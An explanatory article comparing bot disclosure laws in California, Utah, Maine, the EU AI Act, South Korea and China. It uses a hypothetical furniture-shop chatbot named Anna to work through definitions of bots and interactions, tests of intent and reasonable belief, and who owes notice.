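# How bot disclosure laws decide when a person is talking to a machine

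## What bot disclosure laws are and where they came from

A bot disclosure law requires someone to tell people, in stated circumstances, that they are dealing with a machine. California passed one in 2018, when the concern was automated accounts on social media. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Utah passed its law in 2024, and other US states have followed. The laws differ on which machines and conversations they cover, and on whether anyone has to disclose the machine before the customer asks.

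Suppose a customer visits a furniture shop's website to find out why a sofa has not arrived. A chat window opens with a photograph and the words "Hi, I'm Anna." Anna quickly apologises, gives a new delivery date and mentions matching armchairs at a discount. To apply a bot disclosure law to this exchange, a lawyer or regulator has to settle four questions. The first is whether Anna is a machine, which can be hard to tell because an employee might be approving each message or might have taken over halfway through. The second is whether the exchange is the sort of interaction the law covers or something more like an automatic receipt. The third is whether the customer could be misled, or whether anybody would realise at once that Anna is software. The fourth is whether the customer got notice, meaning a statement that they were dealing with a machine, early enough and somewhere they would see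 it. The lawyer or regulator also has to decide whether the shop or the company that built the chat software was responsible for giving that notice.

### Three kinds of rule

Lawmakers have come up with three ways to handle a case like Anna's. They can ban deception but excuse anyone who gives notice, require notice outright, or require a truthful answer to a direct question.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) bans using a bot to communicate with someone in California online, but only if the bot's user meets three conditions. The user must intend to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, must do so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and must be trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A shop that uses Anna only to trace late sofas is outside the law, whatever its customers believe. A shop that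 has Anna claim to own one of the armchairs is much closer to breaking it, but can still avoid liability by disclosing that Anna is a bot. Lawyers call such a provision a safe harbour. Disclosure is therefore a defence, and nothing in the section, read literally, requires it, although the next subsection confusingly sets a standard for "the disclosure required by this section".

Paragraph 1 of Article 50, as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires a company that supplies an AI system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that those people are told they are interacting with an AI system. Failing to tell them is a breach even if nobody intended to mislead them, and the duty applies whether the system sells products or only tracks orders. There are two exceptions. Notice isn't required when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant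 and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI system. It also isn't required for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

Utah's basic rule requires disclosure only when somebody asks. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) required anyone using generative AI in dealings under the state's consumer protection laws to disclose it "if asked or prompted by the person". A year later the legislature replaced that section with a narrower one. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), the customer has to make "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is human. "Are you a real person?" would qualify, but a remark about how fast the other party types presumably would not. The rule helps customers who already have doubts, not those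 whom the bot has completely fooled, since they have no reason to ask. It does rule out lying in reply to a sincere question, and it costs businesses very little.

Bot disclosure statutes combine different kinds of disclosure rules. In Utah, people in licensed occupations must disclose their use of generative AI without being asked. The 2024 act applied this rule to every use of generative AI in the licensed service. Since 2025 it has applied only to "high-risk" interactions, which involve sensitive data such as health records, or advice that a person might rely on for a significant decision. The current chapter, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also contains a safe harbour that bars the state from taking enforcement action over a missing disclosure if the AI system clearly discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the interaction. A Utah shop whose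 chatbot does this does not have to judge whether a customer's question was clear enough to require disclosure.

### Provider and deployer

These two American statutes put the duty on whoever uses the machine. California's ban covers any person who uses a bot. Utah's rule covers a "supplier", roughly the seller in a consumer transaction, that uses generative AI to interact with customers. Under Utah law, a business also cannot defend itself against a consumer protection charge by saying that the AI made the offending statement.

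The AI Act splits the responsibility between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If the furniture shop buys Anna ready-made from a software company, the company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

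Paragraph 1 binds only providers, including those outside the Union. The software company that sells a shop its chatbot, rather than the shop itself, must therefore build in a notice telling customers that they are dealing with a machine, and must do so before selling the product. But a shop can become a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this happens when an organisation develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name, or when it modifies someone else's system, for instance with new training data, and puts the result into service as its own.

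Deployer status depends on who decides how to use the system. An employee who operates it on the company's instructions is not a separate deployer. A company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI in making it.

### Telling a person and marking content

Article 50 also covers content made by AI systems, and these rules are easy to confuse with the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, at one point places that duty in paragraph 2, when it is in paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect their origin. Paragraph 4 requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, and also AI-generated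 text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Notice is about who or what a person is talking to, while marking and labelling are about content that people can copy, forward or print long after a conversation is over. A customer chatting with Anna should get notice even if nobody ever looks at the chat again. The reader of an AI-written news report may be owed a label even though they haven't had a conversation.

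Telling people they are talking to a machine does not satisfy the duty to mark AI-generated content, or vice versa. Customers will not look for a machine-readable mark inside a file. For deep fakes, the European Commission says explicitly that deployers cannot simply rely on the provider's mark and must use a label that people can perceive without special tools. A single product can trigger both sets of duties. If a chatbot generates an image during a conversation, its provider may have to ensure that users are notified and that the image is marked. If the image is a deep fake, the business using the chatbot may also have to label it.

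### From election bots to chatbots

Robert Hertzberg, a California state senator, introduced SB 1001 on 5 February 2018, fifteen months after a presidential election in which automated accounts had been active. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), collected evidence of how widespread such accounts were. Researchers had estimated that as many as 15 per cent of Twitter accounts, roughly 48 million, were bots. Facebook's disclosures to investors suggested that it had as many as 60 million. A company called Devumi had sold more than 200 million Twitter followers to over 200,000 customers, using at least 3.5 million automated accounts. At least 55,000 of these used the names, pictures or other details of real people. An Oxford study of about 19.4 million election posts found that pro-Trump chatbots outnumbered pro-Clinton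 ones by five to one, and that highly automated accounts produced close to 18 per cent of Twitter traffic about the election.

These figures indicate scale, but none measures how many voters or buyers a bot misled. The Oxford researchers counted an account as highly automated if it tweeted at least 450 times with a related hashtag and user mention during the collection period, a threshold that a very active human could also reach.

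Hertzberg described his target as fraud. In *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (Eaves, 2018), he cited companies that inflate their follower counts before selling shares, firms that sell made-up followers, and, most importantly, bots that stirred up both sides of the gun debate within hours of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. A bot like Anna, which answers questions on a web page, did not trouble him because he thought people know it is artificial intelligence. That was probably a fair assumption in 2018, when a typical help window ran on a script.

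The bill narrowed as it moved through the legislature. The March draft covered any bot used online with intent to mislead people, on any subject. It also required platforms with 50 million or more monthly US visitors to take reports of suspect bots from users, act on them within 72 hours and report regularly to the state attorney general. Opponents objected that the definition of a bot was too broad, and free speech advocates also objected. By August the bill no longer required platforms to have systems for spotting undisclosed bots, though Hertzberg told Eaves he still wanted them to. The final act lowers the threshold in its definition of "online platform" to 10 million visitors, but uses the definition only to make clear that the law imposes no duty on service providers of such platforms. According to Plural Policy's record of the bill, *SB 1001* (2018), the Assembly passed it on 30 August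 and the governor signed it on 28 September. It became operative on 1 July 2019. The law firm Cooley called it the nation's first law directly regulating online bots.

Attention was already moving towards machines that hold a conversation. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that could phone a restaurant and book a table. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, reflects this newer concern. The European Commission's guidelines list fraud and impersonation among the dangers, but the stated purpose of paragraph 1 is to let people make informed decisions, adjust how far they trust what they hear, and avoid relying on the system too much. People can trust a fluent answer too much even when nobody meant to fool them, which is probably why the paragraph doesn't mention intent.

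Utah's governor signed the state's act in March 2024, and it took effect on 1 May, according to the National Law Review. Three more AI bills became law in Utah in March 2025. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) describes two of them as narrowing the disclosure duty. The third created rules for mental health chatbots. The revised disclosure duty took effect on 7 May 2025. The bill that revised it also sets an expiry date of 1 July 2027, but that date applies only to a separate chapter on the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, not to the disclosure rules.

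Maine, New York and California also passed laws in 2025. The New York and California laws cover companion chatbots, which keep up a human-like relationship with a user over repeated conversations. The number of bills jumped in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states for that year. Regular disclosure is only one of the categories the think tank uses to sort them, along with age checks, parental consent, content that minors may not see and limits on collecting data.

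In Europe, the last pieces came in the summer of 2026. The Commission published its guidelines on 20 July, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August to both old and new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made only one exception. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the machine-readable marking rule in paragraph 2. That period has ended, and it did not apply to paragraph 1. The provider of an older chatbot that both talks to customers and generates pictures therefore had four extra months to start marking the pictures, but had to tell customers they were talking to a machine from 2 August.

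## What counts as a bot and what counts as an interaction

Each bot disclosure law has its own definition of a bot, so a law might not cover Anna, a shop's chatbot, even if everyone agrees that Anna is a machine. California's definition is the oldest. Lawmakers wrote it with social media accounts in mind, and it doesn't suit chat windows well.

California's *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024) defines a bot as "an automated online account" for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". A lawyer applying this definition to Anna has to decide whether Anna is an account, how much of its activity comes from software, and what it means for a message to result from a person.

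### An account on a website of any size

In the code, "online" covers anything that appears on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, such as a social network. That includes the furniture shop's own site but not an ordinary telephone line, so a voice assistant that answers the shop's phone is outside California's bot law even if it runs on the same software as Anna.

The code does not define "account". An account on a social network has a name, a profile and a history of posts. A chat window on a shop's page may have none of these, since the software starts when a customer clicks. One can argue that Anna is still an account, because the shop probably had to open one with its chat supplier, and because a law about communication on any public-facing website would be strangely narrow if it covered only sites where bots have profiles. But the word more naturally suggests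 social media, and Hertzberg, the senator behind the 2018 law, was not worried about help windows. A later bill, the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025), would have widened "account" to "account or application". Its drafters may have seen a gap in the law, or may only have wanted to spell out what they thought it already covered. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, so the question remains open.

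The size of the website, by contrast, does not matter. But in *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, a Winter 2019 article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, the litigator Richard Schwartz wrote that the law covers only bots on social networks with at least 10 million users, which would exempt a retailer's chatbot. On that reading, Anna could claim to be human and lie about the armchairs without breaking this law.

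The text doesn't support Schwartz. The 10 million figure comes from the definition of "online platform", which requires that many unique monthly US visitors or users in at least seven of the previous twelve months. The ban uses the word "online", which has no threshold. "Online platform" matters only in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 17942* (2025), which imposes no duty on platforms' service providers, so the figure doesn't affect who can break the law. Schwartz's mistake is easy to make because the two definitions have almost the same wording up to the threshold.

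Official summaries can mislead too. The "Existing law" list in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the failed bill, requires a bot to operate on an online platform and to be designed to imitate a human user's account. The code contains neither requirement. The analysis also omits the 10 million figure from its definition of an online platform.

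The misquotation would change which accounts count as bots. An account that posts automatic earthquake alerts without trying to look human meets the real definition but not the misquoted one. An account that imitates a film star's could meet the misquoted definition even if an employee typed half the posts, because that definition omits the "substantially all" requirement.

### "Substantially all", in numbers

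Suppose Anna's account sends 1,000 messages a month. If staff type 60 of them, software produces 94 per cent, and if staff type 300, it produces 70 per cent. Neither share is "all", so both cases depend on whether the share is "substantially all". Ninety-four per cent probably qualifies, since "substantially" would add nothing if it did not allow for a few exceptions. Seventy per cent probably does not, because "substantially all" presumably requires much more than half. The legislature wrote "a majority of months" in the same section when it meant a majority.

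An account stops being a bot somewhere between those two figures, but the code gives no percentage. ABTL published Schwartz's view that the meaning "remains to be determined". A lawyer whose client's account is 85 per cent automated can only guess whether it counts as a bot.

Even the count is uncertain, because the code refers to "actions or posts" without explaining what an action is. Suppose the account on which staff type 300 of 1,000 messages a month also automatically likes posts and follows people 4,000 times a month. Staff now perform 300 of its 5,000 actions, so the automatic share has risen from 70 to 94 per cent, although no customer's conversation has changed. The shop's lawyer would want to count posts alone, while the other side would want to count everything, and the word "or" gives each side an argument.

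The code doesn't set a period over which to count messages. If an account sends 1,000 messages a month, and staff type 300 of them in January and 60 in February, the account is 70 per cent automatic in January, 94 per cent in February, and 82 per cent over the two months. The code also doesn't specify whether a one-word greeting from the software counts as much as a two-page explanation from an employee.

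The larger problem is that these percentages describe the whole account, while each customer has only one conversation. Suppose that in the month when staff type 300 messages, they help 30 customers with ten messages each, and the software helps another 100 customers with seven messages each. Those 100 customers never hear from a human. But because the software sends only 70 per cent of the account's messages, the account is probably not a bot under California's bot law. The law therefore does nothing for those customers, even if the shop has set up the software to insist that it is human and to lie to sell armchairs.

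Suppose that in the month when staff type 60 messages, all 60 go to one customer with a complicated complaint. She has dealt only with an employee, though the account is probably a bot. The shop would not be liable to her, since her conversation involved no artificial identity to mislead her about. Still, the definition gives the wrong answer for her, as it does for the 100 customers who spoke only to software.

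A business could exploit this by having its staff answer hard questions through the same account as the software, which lowers the automated share of the account's activity. The share would rise if the staff used a separate account, but customers who speak only to the software would have the same experience either way.

### "Not the result of a person"

In the 2018 law, it makes more sense to read "the result of a person" as meaning that a person brought about the particular message. Somebody writes every line of a scripted bot's answers, so if writing them were enough, scripted software could never be a bot. The Assembly committee's analysis notes that past chatbots mostly ran on decision trees with canned responses, so that reading would have left the law with few chatbots to regulate.

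On that approach, a manager who writes thirty posts on Monday and has software publish one a day is responsible for each post, and the account is not a bot. If software answers a customer whom nobody at the shop has noticed, no person has brought about the answer. The case is harder to classify when a manager tells a language model every morning to write about armchairs and never reads what it posts. The manager decided to post and chose the topic, but the software chose all the words, and the code doesn't specify which of these matters.

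It also has an odd definition of "person", which includes corporations, partnerships, government agencies and other legal entities. That makes sense in the ban, which has to cover companies that use bots. It makes much less sense in the definition of a bot, because everything Anna posts is arguably the result of the furniture company that runs it. On that reading, no company's bot would meet the definition. A court would almost certainly reject a reading that defeated the statute, but it would have to depart from the code's own definition to do so. The version of AB 410 that the Assembly committee analysed avoided this problem by using the term "human being".

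The definition is also broad enough to cover bots that nobody wanted to stop. Schwartz mentions automatic accounts that report California Highway Patrol activity or earthquakes in Los Angeles, and one that generates pictures from an algorithm. All of them are probably bots, but none is likely to break the law, because the ban requires an intent to deceive. Laws without an intent requirement need other limits, and several put them in the definition of the machine.

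### What the other states count

The Assembly committee's analysis is more reliable on how chatbots work than on the code. A menu bot shows buttons, and each click moves the customer along a decision tree. A rule-based bot scans what the customer types for keywords and returns a stored answer. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT in 1966, matched patterns in what people typed and gave scripted replies, most famously in the role of a psychotherapist. An AI-driven bot has learned patterns from large amounts of human dialogue, and many can compose replies that nobody wrote in advance.

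ELIZA would count as an "artificial intelligence chatbot" in Maine. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) defines the term as software that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text or sound, and the software doesn't have to learn or generate anything. The definition hardly matters, because the prohibition also covers "any other computer technology", so a shop cannot avoid the law by arguing about how its chatbot works. But the law applies only to trade and commerce with a consumer, and only where a reasonable consumer might think they were engaging with a human being. A political campaign's bot that asks for votes and sells nothing is probably outside it, although California's bot law was partly aimed at such bots.

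Utah's definition depends heavily on the technology. The Utah Legislature defines generative AI as a system that has learned from data, is meant to simulate human conversation with a consumer, and produces "non-scripted outputs similar to outputs created by a human" with little or no human oversight. The oversight condition is hard to apply when staff approve messages. The conversation can take place by text, audio or visual communication, so Utah's law covers phone calls and video avatars, which California's bot law covers only when they appear online.

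ELIZA and keyword bots don't meet Utah's definition, and neither does some modern software that has learned from data. Suppose the furniture shop's bot uses a trained model to work out which of 200 stored answers best fits a customer's question. The model can match "my settee never turned up" to an answer about late delivery, and the customer may well think a person has understood the complaint. But an employee wrote all 200 answers, so the outputs are scripted and Utah's disclosure duty does not apply. If the shop lets the model rephrase the stored answers to match the customer's tone, the outputs are arguably no longer scripted and the duty may apply, even though the two versions could look nearly identical to the customer. According to Gluck, Utah's separate rules for mental health chatbots also exclude technology that gives only scripted output, along with technology that merely connects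 someone to a human therapist.

Legislators can defend the limit on practical grounds. Scripted bots repeat themselves and get stuck, so customers usually see through them. A business also knows exactly what its script can contain. However, a script can be convincing in a short, predictable exchange, such as confirming a delivery date.

AB 410 moved California part of the way towards Utah's approach. Its April 2025 version covered accounts and applications that a reasonable person could believe were human, mainly those whose activity was substantially all generative AI output. Because it kept the "substantially all" test, a shop whose staff and software shared one account would still have had to count messages to tell whether the account met it.

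### Chatbots that keep people company

Companion chatbot laws define the machine by the relationship it can offer. Under the California Legislature's *SB 243*, a companion chatbot is an AI system that people use in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Under the definition, it can do this by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship over several interactions. Because the definition covers what a system can do, a company cannot rely only on what it intended the system for. New York's earlier law is more specific. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's law mentions a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to start conversations unprompted, while California's mentions neither, which makes California's definition slightly broader.

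Exclusions considerably narrow California's definition of a companion chatbot. A bot is not a companion chatbot if it is used only for customer service, a business's own operations, internal research, technical assistance or certain kinds of productivity work. The law also excludes video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health and self-harm. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, it excludes stand-alone consumer devices that respond to voice commands, including digital assistants.

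So Anna, which traces late sofas, is not a companion chatbot. But Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the definition may still cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with harmless purposes. The difficulty comes from the word "only" in the exclusion. Suppose a lonely customer returns to the furniture shop's chat window every evening to talk about her day, and the software remembers her and replies warmly. The shop still regards Anna as customer service, but Anna now has a second use and has shown it can meet someone's social needs. The exclusion doesn't make clear whether the shop's purpose or the customer's behaviour decides what the bot is "used" for. A cautious shop would have Anna steer such conversations back to furniture.

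*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only bots that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any bot that simulates human conversation and interaction by text, audio or video.

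That is very close to Maine's wording, but the result for Anna is the opposite. All twelve laws except Hawaii's have exceptions for chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions. In Nebraska, a general chatbot that helps with homework and recipes may be covered even if nobody forms an attachment to it, while a shop's sales bot probably falls under the business exception. Maine's law mainly targets sales bots and may not cover a free chatbot that sells nothing.

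### South Korea and China

South Korea's rule does not depend on conversation. The country's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning and judgment. It defines an "AI system" as a system that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability.

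Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a business to tell users in advance if its product or service runs on generative or "high-impact" AI, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. High-impact AI covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including health care, transport, hiring and loan assessment. A bank's software for assessing borrowers could therefore trigger the duty even if it never talks to anyone. A keyword bot on a furniture site would not trigger it, even if it sounded human, because it is neither generative nor high-impact.

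The duty also depends on who is offering the AI. The Act covers businesses that develop AI systems or use them to offer AI products and services. It does not cover someone who merely uses the output, and Shin & Kim give the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. A shop that offers its customers a generative chatbot probably owes them a notice, because it is offering an AI service, but a shop that uses the same model to draft its social media posts looks much more like the YouTuber.

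China's rule is closer to the American companion chatbot laws. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a draft aimed at addiction and other psychological harms, which the government released in the final days of 2025. The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises their scope as AI services that simulate a person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. This includes emotional care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. Providers must take effective measures to tell users that they are dealing with an AI service and not a natural person.

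The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where the service involves no continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Anna's evening conversations with the lonely customer could therefore bring a Chinese shop within the rules, whatever the shop called its software. California's exclusion leaves more room to argue about the shop's purpose.

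How much emotion is enough, and for how long, remains unclear. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the core concepts need to be more precise and propose combining a general definition with a list of examples. That would help with obvious cases, but probably less with a study assistant that begins by correcting a student's essays and a month later is consoling the student about a break-up.

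### The AI Act's machine

Like Utah's definition, the EU's leaves out simple automatic replies, but it does not require the output to be unscripted. Article 50(1) of the AI Act applies to "AI systems", which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce their output. Under the European Commission's guidelines, traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies do not qualify. Article 50 therefore does not cover a bot that returns the delivery page whenever a customer types "late", even if the bot has a friendly name and photograph.

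The furniture bot that picks among 200 stored answers is a harder case. Its trained model infers which answer fits, so it is probably an AI system even though every answer is scripted. The guidelines list customer support chatbots as inside paragraph 1, but they list AI-enabled search and retrieval as outside it, provided that the tool does not generate or modify content. The shop's bot is a support chatbot that works by retrieval, so it could fit either category. The most likely way to reconcile them is to look at how the tool appears to the user. A search box that returns matching help pages is retrieval. If the same pages arrive one at a time as replies from "Anna", after an apology, the tool is holding a conversation and should probably come with a notice.

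### A two-way exchange

For paragraph 1 to apply, an AI system must also interact with people. The American statutes in this comparison use the word without defining it. California's ban covers anyone who uses a bot to "communicate or interact", and Utah's rule covers suppliers that use generative AI to "interact with" an individual. The Commission guidelines do define it, as one of four conditions. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, restates these in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026). There must be an AI system, its provider must intend it for interaction, the interaction must be direct, and a natural person must be on the other side. Directness matters most when an employee stands between the customer and the software. The last condition excludes exchanges purely between machines.

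The guidelines define interaction as the capability for a two-way exchange of information or actions with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". People must be able to give the system input, which can be speech, a typed message or a physical action such as a pat, and the system must be able to respond in a way that reflects the context. The response can also be an action, so the definition includes robots that never speak.

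A single question and answer is enough to count as an interaction, so a customer who asks a shop's chatbot for the opening hours and then leaves has interacted with it. The machine may also start the exchange. If the shop's AI system emails a customer to ask whether Tuesday suits her for delivery, and can act on her reply, it meets the definition from its first message. A rule that applied only after she replied would come too late, because she would already have decided how to treat the message.

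The guidelines exclude several systems from the definition. A spam filter collects one-time feedback when somebody marks a message as junk, but it never replies. A door that opens when a camera recognises an employee's face collects data passively. The guidelines also exclude recommender systems and tools for translation, transcription and text autocompletion.

Some of these exclusions are hard to derive from the definition. When a customer clicks on a green armchair and the shop's website shows more green armchairs, she has given an input and the recommender system has responded in context. The door also responds to the person in front of it. Route planners that answer a single request are excluded, yet a single prompt and reply can count as an interaction. The phrase about conversational or responsive character must be what separates these cases. Customers don't think of product recommendations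 as the other party to a discussion, so telling them that they are "interacting" with a recommender system would serve little purpose. For recommender systems on online platforms, the guidelines refer instead to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain the main factors behind the ranking.

Suppose AI software runs a social media account that publishes ten posts a day praising the shop's sofas, under the name and photograph of an invented customer. The software cannot read or answer replies. The guidelines list "AI bots on social networks" among the systems in scope, and they accept that an interaction can begin with AI content that prompts a human response. But this account cannot take part in the exchange that follows, so it probably falls outside paragraph 1. The rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content may still apply to its posts. The account is close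 to the standard case under California's bot law, because "communicate" does not require an answer, every post is automatic, and the purpose is to deceive people into buying sofas.

If the shop connects the account to a model that answers comments, the account can hold a two-way exchange, and the AI Act then requires its provider to build in a notice. In California, the change does not affect whether the account is a bot, unless staff start typing enough of the answers themselves.

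### Six cases

The table below compares the definitions using six products the furniture shop might use or sell. The button menu and the scripted FAQ bot follow fixed rules, while the AI chatbot and the telephone assistant generate their own replies. The social media account advertises sofas and cannot answer anyone. The robot pet is a lifelike cat that does not talk but uses a trained model to respond to touch.

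"Yes" means that the law covers the machine and this kind of exchange. The law may still not require notice, for example because nobody would mistake the product for a human.

The robot cat shows that the laws aim to inform people of different things. The Maine, Utah and California laws are concerned with people who think they are dealing with a human, and no one mistakes a cat for a human. Article 50(1) requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Someone who believes the cat is alive doesn't know that, and both the Commission and AKOS treat highly lifelike robot pets as needing a notice.

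| Law | Button menu | Scripted FAQ bot | AI chatbot | Posting-only account | Telephone voice assistant | Robot pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Yes, if it is an "account" | Yes, if it is an "account" | Yes, if it is an "account" | Yes | No, not online | No |
| Maine | Yes, though few would take it for a human | Yes | Yes | Possibly, since it advertises to consumers | Yes | No, it imitates an animal |
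| Utah | No | No | Yes | No, it holds no conversation | Yes | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | No | No | No, if its only use is customer service | No | No, if its only use is customer service | No, it has no language |
| Article 50, paragraph 1 | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | No | Yes | Probably not, the shop is a user | Yes | Only if it runs on generative AI |
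| China's Interim Measures | No | No | No, without continuing emotional interaction | No | No, without continuing emotional interaction | Probably not, it imitates an animal |

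## When a law treats a person as likely to be misled

One customer may realise within seconds that Anna is software, while another thanks her for working so late. Nobody can check what every customer believed, so legislators have chosen tests that a court or regulator can apply afterwards. California's bot law depends on what the bot's user intended. Maine's law and California's newer chatbot laws depend on what a reasonable person would think. Article 50 of the AI Act requires notice unless it is obvious that the person is dealing with a machine. The choice of test determines who has to produce evidence and what that evidence must show.

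### Proving intent

Anyone who brings a case under California's bot law has to prove all three of its conditions and the links between them. The enacted text, as recorded by Plural Policy, makes those links with the phrases "for the purpose of" and "in order to". The shop must have intended to mislead the customer about Anna's identity so that it could knowingly deceive the customer about the content, and it must have intended that deception to help it make a sale or influence a vote.

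Suppose the shop gives Anna a human name, a photograph and a chatty manner because it thinks customers buy more from people than from machines. Anna correctly tells a customer that an armchair is beech, costs $400 and is in stock. The shop has deliberately misled the customer about whom she is talking to in order to make a sale, but it has probably not broken the law, because it hasn't deceived her about the armchair.

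The customer's lawyer could reply that Anna's identity is part of the content. If Anna types "I work in the Fresno showroom", the message itself is false. But if every false claim to be human counted as deception about content, the statute's words about content would add little to its words about identity, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. A middle reading would treat a typed claim as content, but not a name or photograph. The shop would then be safe as long as Anna never talked about herself. The customer has a stronger case on any reading if Anna falsely claims to own the armchair, because the customer might rely on that claim as evidence about the armchair.

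A shop that lies about both a bot's identity and its products might still escape liability if the lies are unconnected. Perhaps it presents Anna as human only because customers are more polite to a human, and separately writes into her script that the beech armchair is oak. Both lies mislead the customer and the shop wants a sale, but it did not lie about Anna's identity to make the claim about the oak more believable. A court might well infer a connection anyway, since people are more likely to believe a salesperson who seems to have handled the chair.

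The word "knowingly" matters more now that language models write the answers. If a model invents the claim about oak, the shop has not knowingly deceived anyone, at least until a customer complains and the shop leaves Anna running unchanged.

Nobody has to prove that the customer mistook the bot for a person. The ban covers using a bot with intent to mislead, so a bot that fools no one can still break the law if its user hoped to fool someone. The best evidence of that intent would come from inside the business, such as an instruction telling the software never to disclose that it is a machine.

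The condition about sales and votes excludes much of what worried Hertzberg, the senator behind the law. The bots in the gun debate after Parkland weren't selling anything, and such bots are outside the ban unless their operator is trying to influence a vote. Free speech objections probably help to explain why the legislature set so many conditions. By 2025 a committee of the California Legislature was describing commercial and political deception as the main worry of 2018, and generative AI had since led to many more bots. AB 410, a bill that failed, would have dropped the intent conditions and required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure that it disclosed that it was a bot at first contact, answered questions about its identity truthfully and did not try to mislead anyone about what it was.

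### What a reasonable person would think

The beech armchair conversation would need a notice in Maine. Maine law forbids using a chatbot in trade "in a manner that may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking she is dealing with a human, unless she receives a clear and conspicuous notice. The evidence is the conversation and the page around it, including the name, the photograph, the phrasing and any artificial pause before each reply. The shop's motives and the truth of what Anna says about the armchair are irrelevant. No customer has to have been fooled, because "may mislead" requires only a risk.

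AB 410 put the same idea in its definition of a bot, with the words "a reasonable person could believe is a human being". Under this definition, a cartoon robot that no reasonable person could take for human would not have been a bot, so the duty to answer truthfully would not have applied if a small child asked the robot whether it was a person. Read very literally, the definition might even have excluded a bot that gave the required notice, since no reasonable person could believe it was human after reading the notice. A court would presumably have judged the bot as it would appear without the notice.

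California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires an operator to issue a clear and conspicuous notification that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human if a reasonable person interacting with it "would be misled to believe" that they are interacting with a human. This wording comes from *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Somebody who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend knows what it is, so the test may never require a notice for such an app, even when users become deeply attached. The test therefore doesn't address people's dependence on a companion they know is a machine.

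Customer service bots, which SB 243 leaves out, now have their own California statute. The version on CalMatters' legislative tracker, *AB 1609* (2026), requires businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally to disclose that a customer service chatbot is not human if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". These businesses also may not represent that the chatbot is human, even if no reasonable person would be misled. A national furniture chain whose Anna says only true things about armchairs would therefore probably need a notice, although California's bot law would not require one. Frankfurt Kurnit's law firm roundup, *California Legislation* (2026), reports that the governor also signed SB 1119, whose new rules for companion chatbots that children use prohibit those chatbots from claiming to be human.

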